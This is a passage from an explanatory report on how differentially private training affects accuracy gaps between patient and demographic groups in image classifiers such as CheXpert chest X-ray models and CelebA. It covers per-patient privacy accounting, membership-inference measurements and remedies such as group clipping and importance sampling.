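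### Does a private model work at other hospitals?

A hospital may also want to use a model trained elsewhere. The Aachen team reports in its 2024 paper that private models did about as well on outside data as ordinary ones, even under extreme privacy, in a companion study of transfer between hospitals. That study's tests include CheXpert.

The 2026 study suggests that the AUC lost to private training at an unfamiliar hospital depends on the model's pretraining data. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained on four of the five collections and tested on the fifth, leaving out each in turn. Without privacy, the average AUC was between 78.5% and 80.3% for all four pretrained starting points. At ε ≤ 1, it was 76.5% for models pretrained on X-rays, a loss of two to four points, and 62.9% for models pretrained on photographs, a loss of more than 15.

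Neither result says whether the loss at an unfamiliar hospital is larger for some groups of patients than for others.

### No comparison by race on CheXpert

Neither Berrada and colleagues' CheXpert analysis nor the 2026 study reports results by race. The 2026 study used lists of images that don't record race or ethnicity. A 2025 review of the field, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, lists age and sex as the groups in studies of chest X-rays, but race for a study of chest CT scans.

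Audits of non-private models, such as the one by Sun and colleagues, already group CheXpert's patients by race, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of private and non-private models by race on this dataset. The larger race gap on MIMIC-CXR is a good reason to do one. The comparison would need many repeated runs, because a test set with 10% of CheXpert's images would contain only about 1,200 images of Black patients.

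There is also little evidence on the errors patients would experience. Berrada and colleagues chose the AUC because error rates require setting a threshold, and they wanted to isolate the effect of training. That is reasonable for a study of training methods, but Lotfinia and colleagues found race gaps in false alarms where the AUCs barely differed. The 2024 Aachen paper measured underdiagnosis only in a separate set of abdominal CT scans.

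### Three X-rays from one patient

All the guarantees so far count one image as one record, although CheXpert has about 3.4 images per patient.

For a patient with *k* images, ε can grow to *k* times its stated value, and δ grows much faster. Each image removed adds a δ and multiplies the δ from the earlier removals by e^ε, so the guarantee for the patient is no worse than

(kε, k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ)

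Berrada and colleagues set δ to one over the number of training images, or about 1 in 223,000. The table shows what the rule gives for patients with different numbers of X-rays:

| X-rays of one patient | If ε = 1 per image | If ε = 8 per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε = 1, δ = 0.0000045 | ε = 8, δ = 0.0000045 |
| 2 | ε = 2, δ = 0.000024 | ε = 16, δ = 0.027 |
| 3 | ε = 3, δ = 0.0001 | ε = 24, δ = 119 |
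| 6 | ε = 6, δ = 0.004 | no guarantee |
| 11 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

For three images at ε = 8, δ is 3 × e¹⁶ ÷ 223,414, or about 119. Since δ is added to a probability, and no probability can exceed 1, any program would satisfy a guarantee with a δ of 1 or more, even one that published all three X-rays.

The rule is slightly wasteful. Adding up the three steps exactly gives a δ of 40 instead of 119, which is still no guarantee.

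A better method is to reanalyse the training run for a patient with three images, because the pair (8, δ) leaves out information about the run that the full analysis can use. A rough calculation from the published batch size, noise level and number of steps, treating the total privacy loss as normally distributed, gives an ε in the low thirties for the patient, with δ unchanged. Tighter accounting therefore gives a real guarantee where there was none. But at ε = 30 the factor e^ε is about ten trillion, and Ponomareva and colleagues don't consider an ε above 10 sufficient evidence of privacy by itself.

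The same calculation for the model at ε = 1 gives an ε of about 3 for a patient with three X-rays, which is a meaningful guarantee. That model's AUC on CheXpert was 86.34%, so decent protection for a typical patient lowers AUC by about 3.6 points instead of 0.7. The protection is still weak for patients with dozens of images.

Making the patient the privacy unit would avoid the problem but require more noise to keep ε the same. A batch of 4,096 patients would contain 6.3% of the 64,540 training patients, whereas 4,096 images are 1.8% of the images, and ε increases with the share of the data in each batch.

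Later studies also give privacy guarantees per image, as *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) and both Aachen studies state. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues explain in 2026 that the software they used samples and clips single images, and they leave patient-level protection to future work. The guarantee does cover individuals for the 2024 study's abdominal scans, because each scan came from a different person.

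### A weak guarantee is not the same as a leak

The guarantee limits what the best possible attack could achieve, and real attacks usually achieve less. Berrada and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They trained 500,000 small models on a dataset with one extra blank image and 500,000 without it, then tried to tell the two kinds apart. For training at ε = 8 on 60,000 pictures, they could show only that the true ε was at least 2.2. With 100 pictures, they could show it was at least 4.3. A better attack might raise these lower limits. The test also covered single pictures of digits, not patients with several X-rays.

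They also showed that an attacker could reconstruct an X-ray from unprotected training. The attacker had the gradient that one CheXpert X-ray produced in the first step of training a small network, and adjusted random noise until its gradient matched. The result looked almost identical to the original X-ray. When they clipped the gradient and added noise to it, the attacker recovered only noise. The attack requires access to individual training updates, which someone with only the finished model wouldn't have.

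### Measuring which patients are exposed

In November 2026, Askari and Golnari measured how much models trained on CheXpert without private training reveal about each patient. They wanted to test whether the patients whose sex, age and race are easiest to read from a network's internal numbers are also the easiest to identify as members of the training set. If so, removing the demographic information might improve both fairness and privacy.

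They took three existing encoders and left them unchanged. On top of each they trained small classifiers, called heads, to predict CheXpert's 14 labels. They measured leakage, meaning exposure to membership inference, as follows:

1. They set aside 10,500 patients and trained 200 heads for each configuration, each on a random half of them. Every patient was therefore in the training data of exactly 100 heads.
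2. For each X-ray and each head, they computed a score for how confidently the head gave the recorded labels.
3. They compared the scores from the 100 heads that had trained on the X-ray with those from the 100 that hadn't. If the two sets of scores overlap completely, membership is impossible to detect.
4. They turned the difference into an AUC, the chance that a head trained on the X-ray scores it higher than one that wasn't. An AUC of 0.5 means no leakage and 1 means that an attacker can always tell.
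5. They gave each patient the highest value among that patient's X-rays.

Suppose an X-ray's score averages 3 among heads that trained on it and 2 among the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The AUC is then about 0.76. When Askari and Golnari assigned membership at random as a check, 99% of patients had an AUC below about 0.61.

Leakage depended heavily on the head and the length of training. The table shows RAD-DINO results from the first set of runs. The leakage column gives the AUC of an attack on all patients together.

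| Head | Diagnostic AUC | Leakage AUC | Patients at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.779 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| Larger network, 5 passes over the data | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
| Larger network, 30 passes over the data | 0.770 | 0.907 | 59.3% |

Training the larger network for longer made most patients identifiable and did not improve diagnosis. A developer could avoid much of this leakage without worsening diagnosis by using a linear head or stopping early, though neither provides a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

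### Removing demographics changes fairness but not leakage

Askari and Golnari then trained a linear classifier to predict sex, race or age group from the encoder's output. They measured how clearly each patient's demographics showed by the probability the classifier gave to the patient's true group, corrected for group size. For RAD-DINO, the classifier predicted sex almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, and reached 0.90 for age and 0.78 for race.

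How readable a patient's demographics were did not predict how exposed the patient was. Across 72 tests on CheXpert, covering different attributes, encoders, heads and repeated runs, the correlation between the two stayed between −0.035 and 0.035. The researchers had set 0.1 as the limit below which they would call the relationship practically zero, and all 72 results fell within it even with their uncertainty included. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a significant correlation. In the NIH collection, the only exceptions were in the other direction, with patients whose age was easier to read being slightly less exposed.

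The study also changed the encoder's output to remove the demographic information that a linear classifier can use. Leakage barely changed, from 0.907 to 0.913 for RAD-DINO with the larger network, but the gaps in underdiagnosis narrowed. With BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on biomedical images and text, the underdiagnosis rate for patients under 40 had been 16.7 points higher than for the largest age group, and this gap fell to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO it fell from 13.6 to 10.1. Diagnostic AUC dropped by one or two points.

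The results by race were less clear. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but the uncertainty range included no change, and with RAD-DINO it fell only from 10.6 to 9.6. With BiomedCLIP, results for patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points better than the reference group to 3.5 points worse. Removing demographic information can therefore help one age group while harming another.

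The removal was also incomplete, since a more flexible classifier could still tell men from women in RAD-DINO's altered numbers with an AUC of 0.994. The experiment shows that removing the easily readable information about sex doesn't reduce leakage, but it doesn't show what would happen if all of that information were removed.

The patients whose data leaked most tended to have many findings, rare findings or X-rays unlike anyone else's. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that the UTKFace examples that were hardest for a model had the weakest privacy. Patients with more X-rays also scored as more exposed, but this effect mostly disappeared when Askari and Golnari averaged the scores for a patient's X-rays instead of taking the highest. They attribute the effect to taking the maximum over more images. That is statistically correct, but an attacker who holds all of a patient's X-rays also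 gets more chances, which is another reason to protect privacy per patient rather than per image.

Askari and Golnari's correlations don't establish that demographic groups are equally exposed. They compare patients whose race is easier or harder to read and adjust for group size, so a difference between, say, Black and White patients as a whole could remain. They cite a larger audit by Knolle and colleagues in which some groups were overrepresented among the most exposed patients, partly because of group size. Askari and Golnari didn't test heads trained with DP-SGD, so it is not known whether clipping and noise would protect unusual patients as well as typical ones.

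## Whether better tuning or modified algorithms remove the added gap

Berrada and colleagues tuned their X-ray models for private training, and on average the gaps by age and sex were no larger than in ordinary models. Most experiments that found larger gaps used settings, such as the learning rate, that worked well for ordinary training. Poor settings might therefore cause much of the gap that private training adds.

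In *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* (2023), de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues used five datasets of personal records to compare an ordinary model, a private model with the same settings, and a private model with settings of its own. They concluded that private training doesn't necessarily widen gaps if developers tune it for performance. This would be a convenient remedy because developers want to tune their models anyway and can do so without group labels.

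The evidence that better tuning removes the added gap is fairly thin. Demelius and colleagues re-analysed the published figures and found that the private model with borrowed settings had a significantly larger AUC gap than the ordinary model on only two of the five datasets. Tuning removed the added gap on one of those two. De Oliveira and colleagues also measured performance by AUC, while most earlier studies reported accuracy.

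### 150 private settings on CelebA

Demelius and colleagues ran their own test on six datasets: four sets of personal records, the handwritten digits with few 8s, and CelebA. On CelebA, they trained a small network to predict gender and compared people with and without eyeglasses, as a stand-in for a demographic group. The private models had ε = 5.

They drew 50 random combinations of settings for ordinary training and 150 for private training, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of passes over the data, activation function, optimizer and, for private training, the clipping bound. They trained a model with each combination five times on different parts of the data and chose the best by average performance.

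The table gives the CelebA results, with all gaps in percentage points. The model with "borrowed" settings uses the best settings from ordinary training and the best of three clipping bounds, since ordinary training doesn't use a clipping bound.

| Measure | Ordinary, tuned | Private, borrowed settings | Private, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.1% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy gap | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
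| Equalized-odds gap | 17.1 | 26.9 | 25.4 |
| Demographic-parity gap | 39.9 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| Precision gap | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| AUC | 99.3% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| AUC gap | 3.3 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Gap in area under the precision-recall curve | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Private training added 3.7 points to the accuracy gap with borrowed settings and 3.9 points with tuned ones. Tuning made the model more accurate overall but didn't reduce this added gap. It reduced the added AUC gap from 5.4 points to 4.0. The equalized-odds gap also fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant.

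The demographic-parity gap hardly changed because most eyeglass wearers in CelebA are men and most people without eyeglasses are women, so even a perfect gender classifier would have a gap of 41 points.

Tuning worked much better on Compas, a set of criminal records used to predict re-arrest. The accuracy gap between men and women was 4.9 points with ordinary training, 11.5 with private training on borrowed settings and 2.7 with private training on tuned settings. On the digits, tuning raised overall accuracy from 89.8% to 91.9% but widened the gap between 2s and 8s from 33 points to 36. Without privacy, that gap was 9 points. On a set of employment records, tuning improved none of the fairness measures.

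Demelius and colleagues conclude that tuning doesn't reliably make private models as fair as ordinary ones, but that it is still better than reusing settings from ordinary training. Those settings sometimes work well for private training and sometimes very badly. Private models with similarly high accuracy also had similar accuracy gaps, so a developer who tunes for accuracy is less likely to end up with an unexpectedly large gap.

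Choosing settings for both accuracy and fairness, rather than accuracy alone, seems to offer little, because the more accurate private models usually had smaller gaps already. It would also require group labels.

The CelebA test used batches of 256 or 512 pictures and a network with two convolutional layers, while Berrada and colleagues used far larger batches and a much larger, pretrained network. The CelebA result therefore shows that tuning a small model isn't enough to close the gap, but private training on a larger scale might still close it.

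### Tuning uses up privacy

Trying many settings weakens the privacy guarantee. Suppose two learning rates give a hospital almost the same accuracy, and one patient's X-rays determine which scores higher. The hospital's choice then depends on that patient's data, but the ε of the final training run doesn't account for the choice.

If a developer released all 150 models from a search, each trained at ε = 5, adding up the guarantees would give a total ε of 750, which offers no meaningful protection. Releasing only the best model reveals much less, but it can still reveal more than a single training run. Borrowing settings from ordinary training doesn't solve the problem, because those runs had no privacy protection, so the developer can't calculate how much the settings reveal.

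Developers can use methods such as private random search, which include the choice of settings in the privacy accounting. Ponomareva and colleagues describe private tuning as still "in its infancy". Demelius and colleagues note that it doesn't yet work well with common practices such as testing each setting on several splits of the data. They also cite a 2024 study by Xiang and colleagues, which found that tuning leaks far less information in practice than the theoretical limit.

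Demelius and colleagues did not count the privacy loss from their hyperparameter search in their ε of 5. This does no harm with public celebrity photographs, but a hospital that used the same procedure would be promising its patients stronger privacy than it could prove.

### A clipping bound for each group

Xu and colleagues, who traced unequal losses to long gradients, designed a version of DP-SGD that gives groups with more long gradients a higher clipping bound. Each step works as follows:

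1. In each group, the program counts how many gradients are longer than a base bound C₀ and how many aren't.
2. It adds noise to these counts, because they also reveal something about the data.
3. It sets each group's bound to C₀ × (1 + r), where r is the share of the group's gradients longer than C₀, divided by the same share for the whole batch.
4. It clips each gradient to its group's bound and adds noise in proportion to the highest bound.

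The method needs a group label for every training example. It is designed to make every group lose the same amount of accuracy under private training, so it does not correct any gap that the ordinary model already has.

The higher bound requires more noise. The earlier batch of 256 had 248 majority gradients of length 0.5 and 8 minority gradients of length 5, with a base bound of 1. All of the minority's gradients exceed the base bound, compared with 1 in 32 for the whole batch, so r is 32 and the minority's bound is 33. Clipping no longer shortens any gradients, but the noise is 33 times as strong. It rises from 10% of the minority's clipped sum under ordinary DP-SGD to 66% of its unclipped sum.

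A lower base bound avoids this extreme. If half of all gradients exceed C₀, r is at most 2, so each group's bound is at most three times C₀.

The method also makes privacy less equal across groups. The noise is scaled to the highest bound, so it protects people in groups with lower bounds more. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, if one group's bound is half of another's, its ε is also about half as large. The group with the higher bound, which needed help with accuracy, gets weaker protection, though never weaker than the stated ε.

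Xu and colleagues tested the method on digits and census records and report that it equalized the losses. *What You See is What You Get* includes a separate test on the Adult census data at ε of about 0.7, with four groups defined by sex and income. The table also shows another remedy, importance sampling, which changes how often training uses each group's records.

| Training | Largest accuracy gap | Overall accuracy |
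|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.0 points | 83.6% |
| DP-SGD | 85.2 points | 80.2% |
| DP-SGD with group-specific clipping | 65.7 points | 83.2% |
| DP-SGD with importance sampling | 24.6 points | 76.6% |

Group-specific clipping removed the whole added gap here and recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The remaining 66-point gap was already present in the model trained without privacy.

The same researchers could not get good results from group-specific clipping on CelebA or UTKFace. They suggest that images may be too different from census tables. Batch size may also matter. Their other private runs on CelebA used batches of about 16 pictures, so a blond man would appear in roughly one batch in seven. With batches that small, noisy counts of each group's large gradients would contain almost no information.

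### Shrinking every gradient by the same factor

Esipova and colleagues argue that unequal clipping turns each training step away from the direction that would help the minority group. Their variant, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, needs no group labels. It scales all the gradients in a batch by the same factor to fit them under the clipping bound, and adapts the bound during training.

In the batch of 256, dividing every gradient by five brings the longest ones down to 1. The minority still supplies 24% of the summed length, compared with 6% when each gradient is clipped to 1. In the example where the two groups' gradients conflict slightly, the step now helps the minority by about 3 units instead of harming it, with noise of 0.8.

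This also shrinks the majority's gradients, which were previously short enough to escape clipping, so noise in any one direction rises from 0.6% of their sum to about 3%.

Esipova and colleagues reported that equal scaling gave smaller accuracy gaps on four datasets, using fixed settings. Demelius and colleagues then tested it across many settings, and on CelebA it beat ordinary DP-SGD in most of them. After tuning both methods, they found an accuracy gap of 8.0 points with equal scaling and 9.3 with DP-SGD, and an AUC gap of 6.5 points instead of 7.3. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with equal scaling (94.6% against 94.4%). The model trained without privacy had an accuracy gap of 5.4 points, so equal scaling removed about a third of the gap that DP-SGD added.

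On the digits, the modified algorithm reduced the tuned model's gap from 36 points to 26. On the four sets of personal records, it mostly made little difference to fairness, and tuning changed which datasets and measures it helped on. Demelius and colleagues consider it a reasonable alternative to DP-SGD because it rarely does harm, but not a reliable fix.

### Drawing rare groups more often

Importance sampling changes which examples enter each batch and leaves clipping unchanged. *What You See is What You Get* introduces DP-IS-SGD, which samples examples from small groups more often and examples from large groups less often, so that each group supplies the same number of examples on average. The average batch size stays the same.

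The researchers divided CelebA into four groups by gender and blond hair, the attribute that the model predicts. An average batch of 16 pictures would then contain four blond men instead of about one in every seven batches. The table shows test accuracy in each group from a comparison for which the researchers don't state ε:

| Training | Blond men | Blond women | Other men | Other women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
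| Ordinary | 42% | 80% | 100% | 97% |
| Ordinary with importance sampling | 38% | 83% | 99% | 96% |
| DP-SGD | 29% | 74% | 100% | 98% |
| DP-SGD with importance sampling | 85% | 92% | 92% | 91% |

The private model with importance sampling has a far smaller gap than even the ordinary model. The test set has few blond men, but a rise from 29% to 85% is much too large to be due to chance.

Importance sampling did not help in ordinary training because the model had already memorized its training pictures. It correctly classified about 99% of the blond men it had trained on and 42% of new ones, so sampling the same pictures more often could do little to improve it. Private training limits memorization. The private model without importance sampling correctly classified about 41% of the blond men in its training set, so sampling them more often had much more room to help.

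The researchers support this with a theorem. If a training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then the average of any measure between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, can differ between training data and new data by at most

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

This is about 46 percentage points at ε = 1 and 99.9 at ε = 8, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing at the privacy levels used in most image experiments. The measured accuracies are better evidence that the effect is real.

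Other groups lose accuracy in exchange. On the CelebA test set, the percentages in the table amount to about 550 more correct answers for blond people and about 1,290 fewer for everyone else. Across privacy levels from ε = 2 to 12, the researchers report that importance sampling reduced the largest gap by 40 to 60 points and overall accuracy by about 8 points. That loss would be hard to justify for sorting photographs by hair color, but much easier to justify if the rare group were patients with a dangerous disease.

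The method also weakens privacy, because ε depends on the example most likely to appear in a batch. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training pictures, but a quarter of each batch must come from them, so each of their pictures appears 29 times as often as it would if all pictures were equally likely to be drawn. By Berrada and colleagues' rule of thumb, ε would be about 29 times as high unless the developer added more noise. As with group-specific clipping, the rare group has the weakest protection, because the noise hides people less well when their pictures appear more often.

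*What You See is What You Get* divides UTKFace into ten groups by gender and race. The largest, White men, has 3,919 training pictures, and the smallest, men labelled "Others", has 563, a ratio of about 7 to 1, compared with 52 to 1 in CelebA. The main text describes the results on the two datasets as similar, but the appendix reports that the gap on UTKFace was about the same with and without importance sampling, and attributes this to the milder imbalance. The appendix is probably more reliable, since its explanation fits the group sizes.

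Extreme imbalance also limits importance sampling. In a collection of 550,000 wildlife photographs, the smallest of 13 groups had only 309, so balancing the groups would require sampling each of those pictures about 137 times as often as under equal sampling. Importance sampling reduced the gap, but overall accuracy fell sharply. The researchers attribute the drop to the high sampling rate, which weakens the privacy guarantee. The method seems most useful for groups rare enough to be neglected but not so rare that protecting them takes overwhelming noise.

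### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all examples, so a model can have a low average error while making many errors on a small group. Group-robust training minimizes the error on whichever group the model does worst on. It needs group labels only during training.

*The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* tests whether this still works with DP-SGD. On CelebA, the researchers trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on public images, to recognize blond hair. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of the four groups, averaged over three runs.

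| ε | Accuracy, standard training | Gap, standard training | Accuracy, group-robust | Gap, group-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 95.4% | 55.6 points | 95.3% | 51.4 points |
| 9.50 | 94.3% | 74.6 points | 89.9% | 3.9 points |
| 5.17 | 94.0% | 73.4 points | 89.1% | 8.0 points |
| 0.99 | 93.2% | 77.0 points | 87.3% | 5.6 points |

With standard training, privacy widened the gap by around 20 points. With group-robust training, the gap almost disappeared, but overall accuracy fell by five to eight points. The same paper reports smaller gaps under strict privacy on four of its five datasets.

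The researchers attribute this to the noise in DP-SGD, which acted as regularization, meaning it kept the model from fitting its training data too closely. Group-robust training is known to work well only with heavy regularization, and they used very little of any other kind.

If that is right, the gap is small because of regularization, not privacy itself. The non-private model did badly with group-robust training because it lacked regularization, and other kinds would have helped it too. *What You See is What You Get* supports this explanation. With a standard, non-private form of regularization, group-robust training reached 84.5% accuracy on CelebA's worst group, compared with 73.0% for standard training. The table therefore shows that group-robust training still works with privacy, but the comparison with the non-private model overstates how much privacy helps.

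One of the four improvements, the smaller gap on US product reviews, also means little because the group-robust model's F1 score fell from 0.90 without privacy to 0.34 at ε of about 1.

The stated ε may also be too low. To find the worst-off group, the program must compare the groups' errors on private data, but the paper describes calculating the noise only from ε, the batch size and the number of passes. Xu and colleagues warn that developers can't simply combine DP-SGD with methods that overweight some examples, because the clipping bound then no longer limits each person's influence. Applying the weights before clipping avoids this problem, but the comparison of the groups' errors still needs its own noise.

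### Does higher accuracy bring smaller gaps?

In the CelebA search, more accurate private models tended to have smaller accuracy gaps, which gives some support to Berrada and colleagues' suspicion that large gaps come from inaccurate models. But the hair-color experiment is a clear counterexample. At ε = 9.50, the standard private model was 94.3% accurate, only about one point below the ordinary model, but its gap was 19 points larger. Blond men are so rare that the model's accuracy on them barely affects its overall accuracy.

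In *The Impact of Generalization Techniques* (2024), Hassanpour, Zarei and colleagues tested whether the techniques that make private models more accurate also make them fairer. Two of them, Mallat and Santana de Oliveira, had also worked on the 2023 study that recommended tuning.

They used much the same recipe as Berrada and colleagues, plus a training method that looks for parameters that still work when changed slightly. On CelebA, they trained a large pretrained network to predict facial attributes and analysed 34 of them. The table gives a measure of gender bias and the average area under the precision-recall curve, weighted so that men and women count equally.

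| Training | Average area | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.3% | 0.011 |
| Ordinary, with the techniques | 77.8% | 0.019 |
| Private, ε = 8 | 54.6% | 0.013 |
| Private, ε = 8, with the techniques | 66.1% | 0.024 |

The techniques improved the private model by 11.5 points and nearly doubled its bias. The ordinary model also became more biased as it improved.

Bias here is how much the model exaggerates a gender imbalance already in the data. If 80% of the people who really have an attribute are women, a bias of 0.024 means that women make up 82.4% of the people the model assigns it to. The increase from 0.013 to 0.024 is therefore about one percentage point, and Hassanpour and colleagues report no margin of error for it.

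This measure can also change while the accuracy gap barely does. In another experiment, Hassanpour and colleagues trained on small pictures of objects in which some classes were mostly in color and others mostly in grey. As they added the techniques, the private model's accuracy rose from about 54% to 65% on both color and grey test pictures, and the two accuracies stayed within 0.3 points of each other. But its bias rose from 0.04 to 0.15, because it relied more and more on color to guess the class.
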